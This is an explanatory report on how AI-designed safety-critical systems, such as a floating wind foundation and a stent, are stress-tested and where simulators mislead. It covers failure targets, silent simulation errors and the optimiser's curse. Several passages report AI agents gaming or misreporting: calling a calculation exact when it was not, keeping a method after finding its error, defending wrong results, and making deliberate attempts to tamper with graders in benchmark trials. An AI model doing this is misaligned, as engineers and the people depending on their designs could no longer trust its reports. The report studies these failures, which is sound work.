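# Stress testing and adversarial evaluation of AI-designed safety-critical systems before deployment

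## AI-designed systems, design bases and safety targets

Stress testing and adversarial evaluation are two ways of finding out how an engineered product fails before people depend on it. In a stress test, engineers run the product at or beyond its expected conditions to see where and how it fails. In an adversarial evaluation, people or algorithms search for conditions that make it fail. Both matter most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Some of these systems are now AI-designed, meaning an AI system generated most of the geometry, circuit, code or parameters, though the finished product may contain no AI.

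### A floating foundation, from requirement to approval

A floating foundation is a moored steel hull that holds a wind turbine upright in water too deep for a tower fixed to the seabed. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt turbine. A large language model runs a chain of ordinary engineering programs, which find an efficient layout for the steel, size the members and simulate the turbine in wind and waves. When a program reports an error or a broken limit, the system changes the settings and tries again. The AI system's design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a 20-megawatt foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years.

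The requirements for the foundation came from outside the AI system. Representatives of the owner, a power company in Guangdong, supplied the site data. The limits came from design codes, including the rules of classification societies, which write technical rules for ships and offshore structures and certify designs against them. In normal operation, the platform's average tilt may not exceed 5 degrees and its maximum tilt may not exceed 10 degrees. No member may carry more load than its allowable capacity. The structure's natural frequency must stay clear of the frequencies at which the turning rotor and its passing blades shake the tower. Total fatigue damage at the welds over a 25-year life may reach only a third of the amount that counts as failure.

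Before anyone outside saw a design, the system scored it with fixed formulas for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. A candidate needed at least 85 points out of 100. Capacity, steel use and cost carry 70% of the weight, so the score mostly measures economy, while the simulations apply the structural limits. Yu and colleagues call the threshold "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". But they sent only one candidate to an outside body, and it had scored 91. One success is not enough to tell whether a candidate with 80 points would have failed, or whether the next one with 86 would pass.

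Experts from the outside body, the China Classification Society, asked for clarification three times, first about the design rationale and basic stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and the platform's behaviour in extreme conditions. The developers replied with further analyses and revised the design, so the version that passed already reflected some human criticism. The society then issued an Approval in Principle, which confirms that a concept meets the relevant codes and can go on to detailed design. Detailed design, inspection during fabrication and final classification are still to come.

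Other countries divide the work in a similar way. In US waters, the Code of Federal Regulations section *What reports must I submit to BSEE before installing facilities* requires the developer to file a design report with the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The report contains the environmental data, loads, chosen standards and full calculations. Unless BSEE waives the requirement, it also includes a certificate from a "certified verification agent" (CVA) who has independently assessed the loads, stress analyses, soil conditions and safety factors. The developer nominates the CVA for BSEE's approval, and the section *How do I nominate a CVA for BSEE approval?* bars anyone who worked on the design. BSEE has 60 business days to object to the report, and the developer must resolve any objection before starting work at sea. Checks continue after the design stage. For a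 foundation in British waters, the certification company ABS Group describes inspections during manufacture and a survey of transport and installation.

### Designed by AI, containing AI, tested with AI

The finished foundation is made of steel and chain and has no machine-learning components. It bends and drifts according to the same physics regardless of who or what designed it. The AI system matters because it may have introduced errors into the drawings, which can be inspected before fabrication begins.

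A product that contains AI poses a different problem, because the trained model keeps making decisions while the product is in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes some of the ways those decisions go wrong. A vision system may operate in weather that its training data did not cover. One classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Tests of such a product have to cover the range of inputs the model will receive in use, and they may need repeating when the model or its surroundings change.

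Much of the existing guidance on AI in engineering concerns AI inside the product. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) makes this point about European aviation guidance and sets out a scheme for AI that produces drawings or calculations, which engineers must then accept or reject. Tan tried the scheme on a segment of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. An AI-written program for the geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The computed stresses also looked favourable, but they did not count as a pass because there was insufficient evidence that they would hold steady on a finer simulation grid, so the matter went to an engineer for judgement. Neither decision depended on how the AI had produced the geometry.

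AI can also be used to test products that people designed. In *Comparison of Probabilistic Structural Reliability Methods for Ultimate Limit State Assessment*, Wang, Gramstad and colleagues (2023) needed the blade loads on a wind turbine under many wind conditions. They replaced the slow simulator with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that ETH Zürich had fitted to simulated results. The danger in such testing is that an inaccurate model could lead engineers to accept an unsound design or reject a sound one. The surrogate represented a turbine with a hub height of 90 metres, while the wind data were for heights of 83 and 150 metres. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against using the load values directly and rely on them only to compare methods.

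A single project can combine an AI-designed floating foundation, a turbine with a learned controller, and a surrogate model used to test them together. If the platform capsizes in simulation, the fault may lie in the hull, the controller or the surrogate, and each calls for a different repair.

### The design basis and the ways a design can violate it

The design basis is the set of requirements, loads, conditions, physical models and acceptance criteria that a design has to satisfy. For the foundation, it includes the waves and winds at the site, the 25-year life, the tilt limits and, less obviously, the equations inside the simulator. A typhoon stronger than any in the load list would be a beyond-design-basis event, as would a ship collision if the list didn't include one.

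Much of a design basis comes from existing standards. The classification society DNV (2025) publishes one for floating wind turbines, intended for both designers and the third parties who assess their work. A common standard lets the two sides compare results, but an error in it would affect both the design and its assessment. Floating wind is a young field, and DNV says that its standard inherits the list of load cases from turbines on land and on fixed foundations, and that current standards lack calibrated safety factors for the tower and substructure. DNV objects that the inherited requirements are too broad and add cost, which is a less serious problem than a missing load case would be.

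Within the design basis, a limit state marks the boundary between acceptable behaviour and failure. Engineers write it as a function that turns negative when the system fails. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, it is capacity minus load:

g(X) = y − Y(X)

Here X stands for the uncertain inputs, such as wind speed and turbulence, Y(X) for the load they produce and y for the load the structure can bear. The same form works for tilt. With a limit of 10 degrees, a tilt of 8 gives g = 2 and a tilt of 11 gives g = −1. If f(x) is the joint probability density of the inputs, the probability of failure is the share of that density lying where g is negative:

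P(failure) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x for which g(x) < 0

Codes sort a structure's many limit states into ultimate (strength under extreme load), fatigue, serviceability (fitness for normal use) and accidental (survival after damage).

In a sound design, most of that integral comes from the tail of the distribution, where events are rare and extreme. A standard example for offshore structures is the 50-year load, which occurs on average once in 50 years. The chance of meeting it is about 2% in any one year and about 40% over a 25-year life, so a designer has to assume it may well happen. Estimating even this moderate tail involves guesswork. For a site off South Brittany, Wang and colleagues used a wind distribution based on 32 years of data, but the data did not include turbulence, so they used a formula based on an international standard.

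Verification checks that a design meets its specification, and validation checks that meeting it is enough for the real use. An engineer who recomputes the stresses in the hull and compares them with the allowable values is verifying the design. An engineer who asks whether the wave model behind those stresses describes the actual sea is validating it, which is usually harder. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that breaking waves, slamming and some failures under misaligned wind and waves call for wave-basin tests or very heavy computation. Their claims about surviving typhoons still need to be tested with a full-scale prototype. Tan describes the gap between verification and validation more formally, noting that a checker can be sound relative to a specification that leaves out part of the requirement.

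A British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery, traced 44% of the failures to the specification and 15% to design and implementation (cited in International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2022). The sample is small, but it suggests that checking a design against its specification would have missed many of the causes.

In a stress test of the foundation, the tester decides in advance which condition to make worse, and might flood one compartment, cut a mooring line, or raise the waves step by step until something breaks. In an adversarial evaluation, an optimiser could vary wave height, wave period and wind direction together and keep whichever combination puts the most tension on the moorings. That combination may include a medium-sized wave at an awkward angle, which no one would have thought to test.

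Suppose the platform can survive losing one mooring line but not two. If each line has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking in a given year, and the lines fail independently, the chance that a particular pair will both break that year is one in a million. This figure is wrong if the lines came from a faulty batch of chain, or if engineers underestimated the wave load they used to size every line. Either would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several components. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, counts a set of failures as a single failure if nobody can show that they are independent.

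### How rare failure has to be

Regulators and standards bodies give figures for acceptable failure, but the figures measure different things. The aviation figure below is the FAA's. The core-damage figure is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goal, and the large-release figure comes from EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute. The ranges for industrial safety functions follow the IEC's scheme, as restated by the instrument maker PR electronics. The last figure is one that DNV GL (2020), now DNV, proposed for floating wind.

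| Field | Failure | Target | Rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, aircraft systems | One catastrophic failure condition | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | Average probability per flight hour |
| Nuclear power, US | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ | Events per reactor-year |
| Nuclear power, US | Large early release of radioactive material | 10⁻⁵ | Events per year, for one plant |
| Industrial safety function, top level, rarely needed | Function fails when called on | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Failures per demand |
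| Industrial safety function, top level, in continuous use | Dangerous failure of the function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Failures per hour |
| Floating wind structure, consequence class 1 | Failure of the overall structure | 10⁻⁴ | Probability per year |

In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA calculates a condition's rate by dividing the number of times it is expected to occur, over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The target applies to each condition separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it comes from allowing fewer than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together and dividing that among about 100 conditions that could each cause one, which leaves about one per billion hours for each. The target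 covers systems and equipment, while other requirements cover the main structure of the aircraft. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. Meeting the target is, in the FAA's words, "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

The nuclear figures describe different stages of an accident. A damaged core need not harm anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds, so the target for a large early release is ten times stricter than the target for core damage. In a policy paper, the NRC (1998) mentions an even lower figure of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a large release, but as a proposal for further study. EPRI describes the core-damage and early-release objectives as widely used in the US and finds significant margins between them and the health goals they serve.

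An industrial safety function is a protective action, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, which is one of the IEC's examples. Each occasion on which the plant needs that action is called a demand. The IEC grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 4 function reduces the risk by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, which means it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. This figure describes only the protection, and how often anyone dies also depends on how often the pressure rises. In another IEC example, a function that reduces the risk 80-fold cuts deaths from one every 10 years to one every 800 years.

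These units make the targets look further apart than they are. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and only just meets the overall goal of 10⁻⁷ per hour has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of a system-caused accident each year. That is somewhat above the yearly targets for core damage and for the loss of a floating wind structure, though the consequences are hardly comparable.

DNV GL proposed its figure of 10⁻⁴ a year because it had no complete formula for safety against capsizing for every type of floater. Designers would have to demonstrate the probability in some other way. Over 25 years, that rate gives a probability of about 0.25%, compared with a 40% chance of meeting the 50-year load. Nobody can confirm such a rate by watching one foundation, because it would stand for 10,000 years on average before failing.

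Anyone judging the foundation before it goes to sea therefore faces three questions. What should the tests cover, given that the load list comes partly from other kinds of turbine? How can a simulation include events far rarer than any in three decades of wind data? And what problems could the tests miss if the designer, the simulator and the reviewer all relied on the same description of the sea?

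## How AI systems produce engineering designs and which errors remain

Researchers have built design loops for brackets, mechanisms and optical chips, similar to the one behind the floating foundation, and have recorded the errors that occur. Some stop the loop with an error message. Others let it finish and produce a design whose numbers look good, so later testing has to find these errors.

### A design loop, step by step

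*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs aluminium parts to carry loads. It starts from a load case, a file that lists the part's supports, the forces on it and the space it may occupy. One language model writes a plan, and another turns the plan into a program that draws the part. A third compares images of the part with the plan, and uses software to check that the part is in one piece and fits the space. A fourth runs a finite-element analysis, which divides the part into small elements and computes the stress in each. The analysis yields a safety factor, which is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently divided by the highest stress in the part. If the factor is below 2 or above 5, or any other check fails, the models revise the design, for up to ten rounds of about half a minute each. The models can read the check results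 but cannot alter them.

With the stress analysis, 49 of 83 designs reached the target range, compared with 6 of 27 when the models could judge a design only by its appearance. Much of the gain came from trimming excess material, since without the analysis at least half the designs from each of the four models were stronger than necessary. The analysis did not always make weak designs rarer, and a quarter of the designs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, were too weak with or without it.

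Errors can enter at every step of such a loop, starting with the requirement. Suppose an engineer wants a wall bracket that holds 1,000 pounds-force (about 4,450 newtons), but the load case records 1,000 newtons. A heavy first draft might have a safety factor of 12 under the recorded load and 2.7 under the real one, so it would still hold. But because 12 is above the target range, the loop removes material until the factor is 3. The finished bracket has a factor of 0.67 under the real load, and it bends. Berger and colleagues avoided this risk by supplying loads, supports and units in a fixed format, but in practice a person or a program has to write that file.

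Language models often specify the wrong physical problem when they write simulation input files. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) examined files that three language models had written for MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform. Between 41% and 60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the intended one, and the difference usually changed the solution. A checking program could read the equations from each file and compare them with the intended ones without running the solver. Sending the result of this check back to the model helped only to the extent that the intended problem had been stated correctly. If the model had written that statement itself and misread the problem, the error carried through the check.

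Geometric faults are easier to catch. The most common failures in Berger and colleagues' tests were parts that stuck out of the permitted space and parts made of disconnected pieces. The loop checks for both.

The simulation setup is harder to check. The solver needs boundary conditions, including how the wall holds the bracket. If the model leaves out the supports, the solver usually fails, because nothing stops the bracket from drifting away. If the model clamps the whole back face when the real bracket hangs from two bolts, the solver runs normally but misses the high stress around the bolts. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes similar cases, in which a language model assigns a permissible material to the wrong region or combines settings that are each valid but do not fit together. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) found the same pattern in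 simulations of moving atoms, where models also had trouble converting units. The agent's tools caught faults in a script's structure, but a person still had to find faults in the combination of settings.

A correct set-up may still omit important physics. Berger and colleagues' safety factor compares stress with strength under a steady load. It does not account for buckling, which can happen in a slender strut at a much lower stress, or for fatigue, which can crack a vibrating one. Their loop would also accept a part that no workshop could make, such as one with a cavity that no cutting tool can reach, because they left manufacturing checks to future work.

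The model then has to interpret the result. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) reports simulations in which a substance seemed to run out only because the equations failed to conserve it. It also describes an agent that defended a wrong result with sophisticated and consistent physical arguments, so that further prompting strengthened the defence without correcting the error. Berger and colleagues found that results tended to become less stable over successive rounds of revision.

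### Errors that give no warning

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts errors by their effect. A benign error has little effect, such as when a model uses a simulation time step of 1 femtosecond instead of the requested 2. A loud error makes the program fail. A silent error lets the program finish with plausible but physically meaningless output. In one example, a 3-femtosecond step corrupts the thermodynamics without causing a crash, and an engineer could find the mistake only by reading the script.

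In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) measured how common silent errors are. They asked language models to turn written descriptions of mechanisms, from pendulums to four-wheeled cars, into working simulations. Each model took 1,000 tests, made by varying the dimensions and other values in 50 tasks. An expert had written a reference simulation for every task, and software compared the structure, parameters and computed motion of each model's simulation with those of the reference.

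Averaged over the eight best open-weight models, which anyone can download, 9.9% of the tests never produced a completed simulation. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but failed the comparison with the reference. Gerstmayr and colleagues attribute these cases to physical or kinematic errors that are hard to detect. The 17.1% can also include tests where the model chose the wrong components from a list at the start. Counting only tests where the computed motion departed from the reference, the figure is 12.6%. Most of the eight models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning reduced several types of error in the models that used it, but it did not raise every model's overall score.

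The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 99.7% of its simulations and passed the full comparison on 91.4%. Out of every 1,000 tests, about 3 failed visibly and 83 ran but were wrong in some respect. It made fewer errors of both kinds than the open-weight models, but almost all of its remaining errors gave no warning.

These errors can be ordinary. In one task, the model has to stand a table on the ground, given a drawing whose origin is at the centre of the tabletop. The correct height for the origin is the length of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models used only the length of the legs, which sinks the feet into the floor by half that thickness.

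People make such mistakes too. Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best model exposed about as many human errors in their task descriptions and reference simulations as it made.

A simulation that finishes with wrong results is more dangerous than one that crashes, because engineers may build a part from those results. The calculated stresses determine how thick the part is, and engineers then cite the same stresses in the design report as evidence that the part is strong enough. A reviewer who reruns the file will get the same numbers. Gerstmayr and colleagues could count these silent errors only because an expert had already solved each task, and a new product has no such solution to compare with. They suggest comparing simulations that different models or programs have produced independently, which works as long as the models do not share the mistake.

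Asking a model to check its own work is less promising. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write finite-element code and tests that distinguish correct from incorrect code. The study identified six kinds of failure in AI agents' own verification when they submitted incorrect programs as finished.

The difficulty extends beyond mechanics. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Systems*, surveyed more than 275 papers on software and chip design and found that AI now generates candidate designs quickly, but the ways of evaluating them are still slow, expensive or incomplete. In their account, the most reliable workflows check the model's output with simulators, proof tools or other independent methods instead of relying on the model to be right.

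### How often the designs meet their requirements

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined designs rather than simulations. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) tested design without a loop. They gave GPT-5.5 catalogues of parts, but no solver or explicit engineering model, and asked it to choose the components for a small quadcopter and a line-following wheeled robot. Across 30 trials, the goal was the lowest cost, the highest speed or the largest payload.

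Wilhelm and colleagues could not verify any of the 30 designs as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts whose catalogue entries lacked a property needed for the check. The missing property was often a motor's continuous power, the power it can sustain. GPT-5.5 could have reasoned from peak power, which a motor can deliver only briefly, but a quadcopter that relies on peak power to hover may not stay up for long.

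These verdicts depend on the engineering model used to check the designs, which GPT-5.5 drafted and a designer corrected. For the line-following robot, Wilhelm and colleagues also had a model that an expert had written independently. Of the 69 best designs according to the expert's model, only 29 were verifiably feasible under the other one. In the opposite direction, 7 of 34 passed. The models differed most in how they treated the battery. The expert had counted all of its listed energy, while the other model allowed for losses and assumed that only part of the energy was usable.

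*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI agents with a full design loop. The benchmark contains 26 tasks on photonic devices, which guide and filter light on chips. In 16 open-ended tasks, the agent receives only a specification. In the other 10, it has to rebuild a device from a published paper. In one open-ended task, the agent has to design a chip that sorts four wavelengths of light into four channels using electrically heated rings, while keeping the power low and preventing the heat of one ring from disturbing its neighbours. Agents normally had two hours and could submit a limited number of drafts for evaluation. A separate evaluator, which the agents could not inspect, then rebuilt each final design and simulated it again.

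Momeni and colleagues tested 11 configurations on 26 design tasks, each configuration pairing a language model with software that lets it use tools. A design was valid if it satisfied every constraint, such as minimum widths, correct wiring and temperature limits. To pass, it also had to reach at least 95% of each performance target. Three configurations tied for the highest pass rate, with five of the 26 tasks (19.2%). One of them, GPT-6 Astra, produced valid designs on all 16 open-ended tasks but passed only two. Across all configurations, 70 of the 176 open-ended submissions were invalid.

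Part of the shortfall may arise because no design can meet every target in some of the open-ended tasks. The experts who wrote those tasks showed that each has a valid solution, but this does not establish that any design meets all the targets. The rebuilding tasks are a fairer comparison because their targets come largely from published devices. On those tasks, the best configurations passed 3 of 10.

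When Momeni and colleagues doubled the time limit for GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the weaker models, the number of open-ended tasks with a valid design rose from three to six out of 16. In one recorded case, the model found a sign error, calculated the correction and then kept using the uncorrected method. Gemini 4 Argon described a heating calculation for isolated components as exact, although the evaluator models 30 heat sources that affect one another. Another language model identified these errors, and nobody has yet compared its judgements with those of human reviewers.

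The benchmark also shows why one check is rarely enough. A submitted optical switch satisfied the fabrication rules even though its layout connected each of two heaters to three metal circuits. A separate wiring check rejected it.

None of these devices is safety-critical. A wavelength filter that misses its target loses data or wastes power. Momeni and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as a measure of general engineering ability. The shortfalls were visible because the evaluator measured the performance that each specification required. It cannot measure what its simulator leaves out, so a device that passes may still behave differently once built. An agent that revises its design against such an evaluator could even exploit those gaps.

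### A student jet engine and a printed test vehicle

Physical tests of designs made with AI are still scarce. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes one set, from a competition called the JARVIS Challenge. The competition gave 31 undergraduates in seven teams four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with AI as their main engineering partner. The engine had to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust on ordinary jet fuel and complete five 60-second runs. Students had almost unlimited use of leading language models, as well as commercial design software and MIT's workshops.

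Three teams reached the final, and two of them had completed full engine tests by the end of May. Fast and Fractured used AI heavily to compare possible layouts and weigh design choices. None of its members had worked on gas turbines before, yet it was the only finalist whose small combustor lit at the first attempt. Its full engine test ended early when the rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized. The winning team, 811 Crew, resisted using AI throughout and relied on its members' knowledge of propulsion and machining. Its engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust. MIT AeroAstro does not detail how the third finalist used AI or report whether the winner completed all five runs.

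MIT AeroAstro does not identify why the rotor seized, so its account does not support blaming AI. Rotors can rub because the drawing specifies too small a gap, a part is inaccurate, the assembly is poor or the metal expands more than expected. The two teams differed in experience as well as in their use of AI. Faculty reviewed every team's progress each week and sometimes gave hints, such as asking whether the students knew what a rabbet fit was (a machined step that keeps one part centred on another). The students made the decisions, so neither engine clearly counts as AI-designed.

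The competition shows that novices with AI help can get from a blank page to a running test in weeks. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially speed up the engineering of safety-critical hardware, but that the outcome still depends on judgement and the pace depends on manufacturing. Elizabeth Tupaj of 811 Crew said more bluntly that AI is good at finding and organising information but "can't do design". Any failure in a new engine should happen on a test stand with staff there to ensure safety, and that is where the rub was found, whatever caused it.

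In the other case, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a test vehicle called Aires Tide. NNSA (2026) reports two successful flight tests in May 2026, in which the vehicle fell from 32,000 feet over a proving ground in Utah. The agency says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing.

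The flights show that a vehicle developed partly with AI can go from design to flight quickly, but they provide little evidence of how well AI designs. NNSA does not state which decisions the AI made, what the instruments measured or what counted as success, and the savings may come as much from the printing as from the AI. Two successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a vehicle that fails on half its drops would still succeed twice in a row one time in four.

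## What happens when a design is optimised against the simulator that judges it

When the same simulator is used both to optimise a design and to evaluate the result, its estimate of the final design's performance tends to be too favourable, even if the simulator is right on average and every input is correct.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a loop produces N candidate designs, and a simulator estimates how much spare strength, or margin, each one has:

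estimated margin = true margin + simulator error

If the errors average zero, the estimate for a randomly chosen candidate is right on average. But the loop keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. A candidate can have the highest estimate because its true margin is large or because its error happens to be favourable, so the selected candidate's error is usually positive. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of what is being sold. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

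The effect is easiest to calculate when all candidates have the same true margin and the errors follow a normal distribution. The winner's lead is then entirely error, and on average it equals the largest of N random draws from that distribution, where N is the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Expected overstatement, in standard deviations of the error | Overstatement if the standard deviation is 4% |
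|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13% |

An engineer who asks for a 10% margin and sees 10% on the best of 100 simulated candidates may have no margin at all. The overstatement of the margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, but a fast simulator makes it easy to run thousands.

The overstatement is smaller when the candidates' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. The overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because its simulation contained an error.

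*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the winner's expected overstatement, (1 − h²)sκ, where s is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the number in the table's middle column. If the standard deviation is 3% for true margins and 4% for the solver's error, then s is 5% and h² is 0.36. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate out of 100 is still sensible, but its estimate should not be believed. It looks about 12.5 points better than the average candidate, and only 4.5 of those points are real.

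A pass mark has the same effect on a single candidate. If a design's true strength is 4% below the limit and the solver's error has a standard deviation of 4%, the design passes about one time in six. When it does, the solver has overestimated its strength by about 6% on average.

Design loops differ from these examples in two ways. Successive candidates resemble one another, so their errors do too, and 100 candidates may count as far fewer independent draws. But a simulator's error is mostly the same each time it runs the same input, so repeating the run does not average it out, and a loop that seeks better scores can move steadily towards the kind of shape that the simulator overrates.

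*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured a related gap in engineering work by AI agents. The agents developed solutions using cases they could see, and a separate program scored the results on both those cases and hidden ones. On a 100-point scale, scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones across 21 tasks, and 13 points higher on the five physical engineering tasks. The optimiser's curse explains only part of the gap, because some hidden cases deliberately tested different conditions. In a task on concrete buildings, where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, the gap was at most about 3 points.

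The visible scores were still useful for choosing between designs. In physical engineering, picking the best of eight attempts by visible score achieved 71% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have achieved. A test can rank designs fairly well even when its scores are a poor measure of how good the chosen design is.

### When the search finds a fault in the simulator

A simulator fault can inflate a design's measured performance much more than ordinary error can. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model write programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions. A simulator of sunlight and shadow scored each arrangement by its energy over one day. The first winning arrangements were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung in mid-air because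 the simulator traced light and did not model physical support.

A coding agent added a check that every panel connects to the ground through its neighbours. The next winning designs contained overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator mishandled the tiny gaps between them, so light passed through solid material and several panels collected the same light. After another round of corrections, the best design of equal panel area produced 2.9% more energy than an earlier human design, an open cube.

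*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that is harder to see than a floating panel. It arose with Tosca, a conventional shape optimiser that uses no language model. The part was a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. Surgeons expand it with a balloon, which strains the metal at the bends. Tosca was set to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and it did so by 39%. Meanwhile, strain built up in fixed patches beside those surfaces, which the target did not cover, and peaked at about 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. Beyond the range of that data, the simulator held the stress constant, so further stretching did not increase the stress it calculated.

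A separate score based on strain in the bends exposed the problem. It improved by 10% in the first few simulations and then drifted, while Tosca's target kept falling. Starostina and colleagues think an expert with a different set-up might well get Tosca to work on the stent.

A design can also meet a limit without improving, because of how the limit is expressed. In early trials on the stent, two of three proposals from the language model GPT-6 Astra made it longer, and a longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage when it expands. Starostina and colleagues therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

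None of these cases required an attempt to cheat. Cole and colleagues found deliberate attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader ran separately on its own copy of the checking code.

### Lost material and small imperfections

An optimiser that minimises weight removes any material that isn't needed to carry the loads in the simulation. Suppose a wall bracket has a side brace that carries nothing when the load pulls straight down. If the simulation includes only downward forces, removing the brace saves metal and leaves every computed stress unchanged. The bracket may then fold if someone knocks it sideways with a ladder. A human designer might have kept the brace out of habit, without calculating what it was for.

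The stent is a mild example of this. The simulator that guided GPT-6 Astra left out crimping, the step in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. In that simulator, one of the AI's designs had about 25% less strain in its bends than the original. Starostina and colleagues then tested this design in a slower model of the whole process, which the AI had never used. In that model, the strain reduction was 14%, the stent needed about 16% more crimping force, and neighbouring tips touched when it was fully crimped.

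The design was still better in important ways, since its most damaged spot had 63% less damage than the original's. But a larger share of its metal passed the threshold at which small voids start to join up (8.6% compared with 7.0%). The slower model also used a different alloy and sequence of loads, so the drop from 25% to 14% does not measure the optimiser's curse alone.

Thin structures can also fail by buckling, in which a slender strut under compression suddenly bows sideways. An early approach to saving weight assumed that the lightest structure fails in several ways at the same load, since spare capacity against any one kind of failure means spare material. However, buckling modes with similar loads can combine. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) explain in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* that this makes the structure more sensitive to imperfections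 and lowers the load it can actually carry.

Their analysis builds on a theory that the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter developed in the 1940s. Near the buckling point, the load follows approximately

λ/λ₁ = 1 − Δ/ξ + αξ + βξ²

where λ is the load, λ₁ the buckling load of a perfect structure, ξ the size of the buckling deflection and Δ the size of the imperfection. The slope α and curvature β describe whether the structure can carry more load or less once it starts to buckle. If α is negative and β is small enough to ignore, the highest load the structure reaches is

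λ_max/λ₁ = 1 − 2√(|α|Δ)

Ferrari and Sigmund give a slope of about 0.38 in magnitude for a simple frame. At that slope, an imperfection of 0.001 lowers the peak load by 4%, and one of 0.01 lowers it by 12%. Even a tiny flaw has a noticeable effect because the reduction grows with the square root of the imperfection. A simulation of the perfect shape leaves out this reduction. Specifying a minimum buckling load does not control it either, because two designs with the same buckling load λ₁ can have different slopes.

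Physical tests agree with the theory. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels, designed by an optimiser based on simple buckling theory, until they collapsed. All five failed with strong interaction between buckling modes. A lattice dome in Bucharest collapsed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical load for a perfect dome. In *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) note that tubes such as wind turbine towers always have manufacturing defects and many buckling modes at nearly the same load, so their strength varies widely.

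### The AI Engineer and its automated reviewer

Yu and colleagues' system, The AI Engineer, designed the floating foundation for the 20-megawatt turbine. It starts from a published reference platform. One optimiser removes steel from lightly stressed regions and adds it where stress is high. The system then widens the layout to suit the larger turbine, and a second optimiser adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses over 100 rounds to minimise weight, using a quick static calculation to save time. Zwind, a full simulator of wind, waves and moorings, then tests the result. If the design breaks a limit, it goes back for changes. Zwind therefore helps to steer the search and supplies evidence for the final design.

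The resulting design uses 8.1% less steel per megawatt than TuQiang, the human-made foundation. This saving is calculated by adding up the steel in the parts, so the optimiser's curse does not inflate it, but the simulations may overstate the strength of the steel that remains. Detailed design may also add some steel back. The estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower, which suggests that the cost estimate depends largely on the amount of steel.

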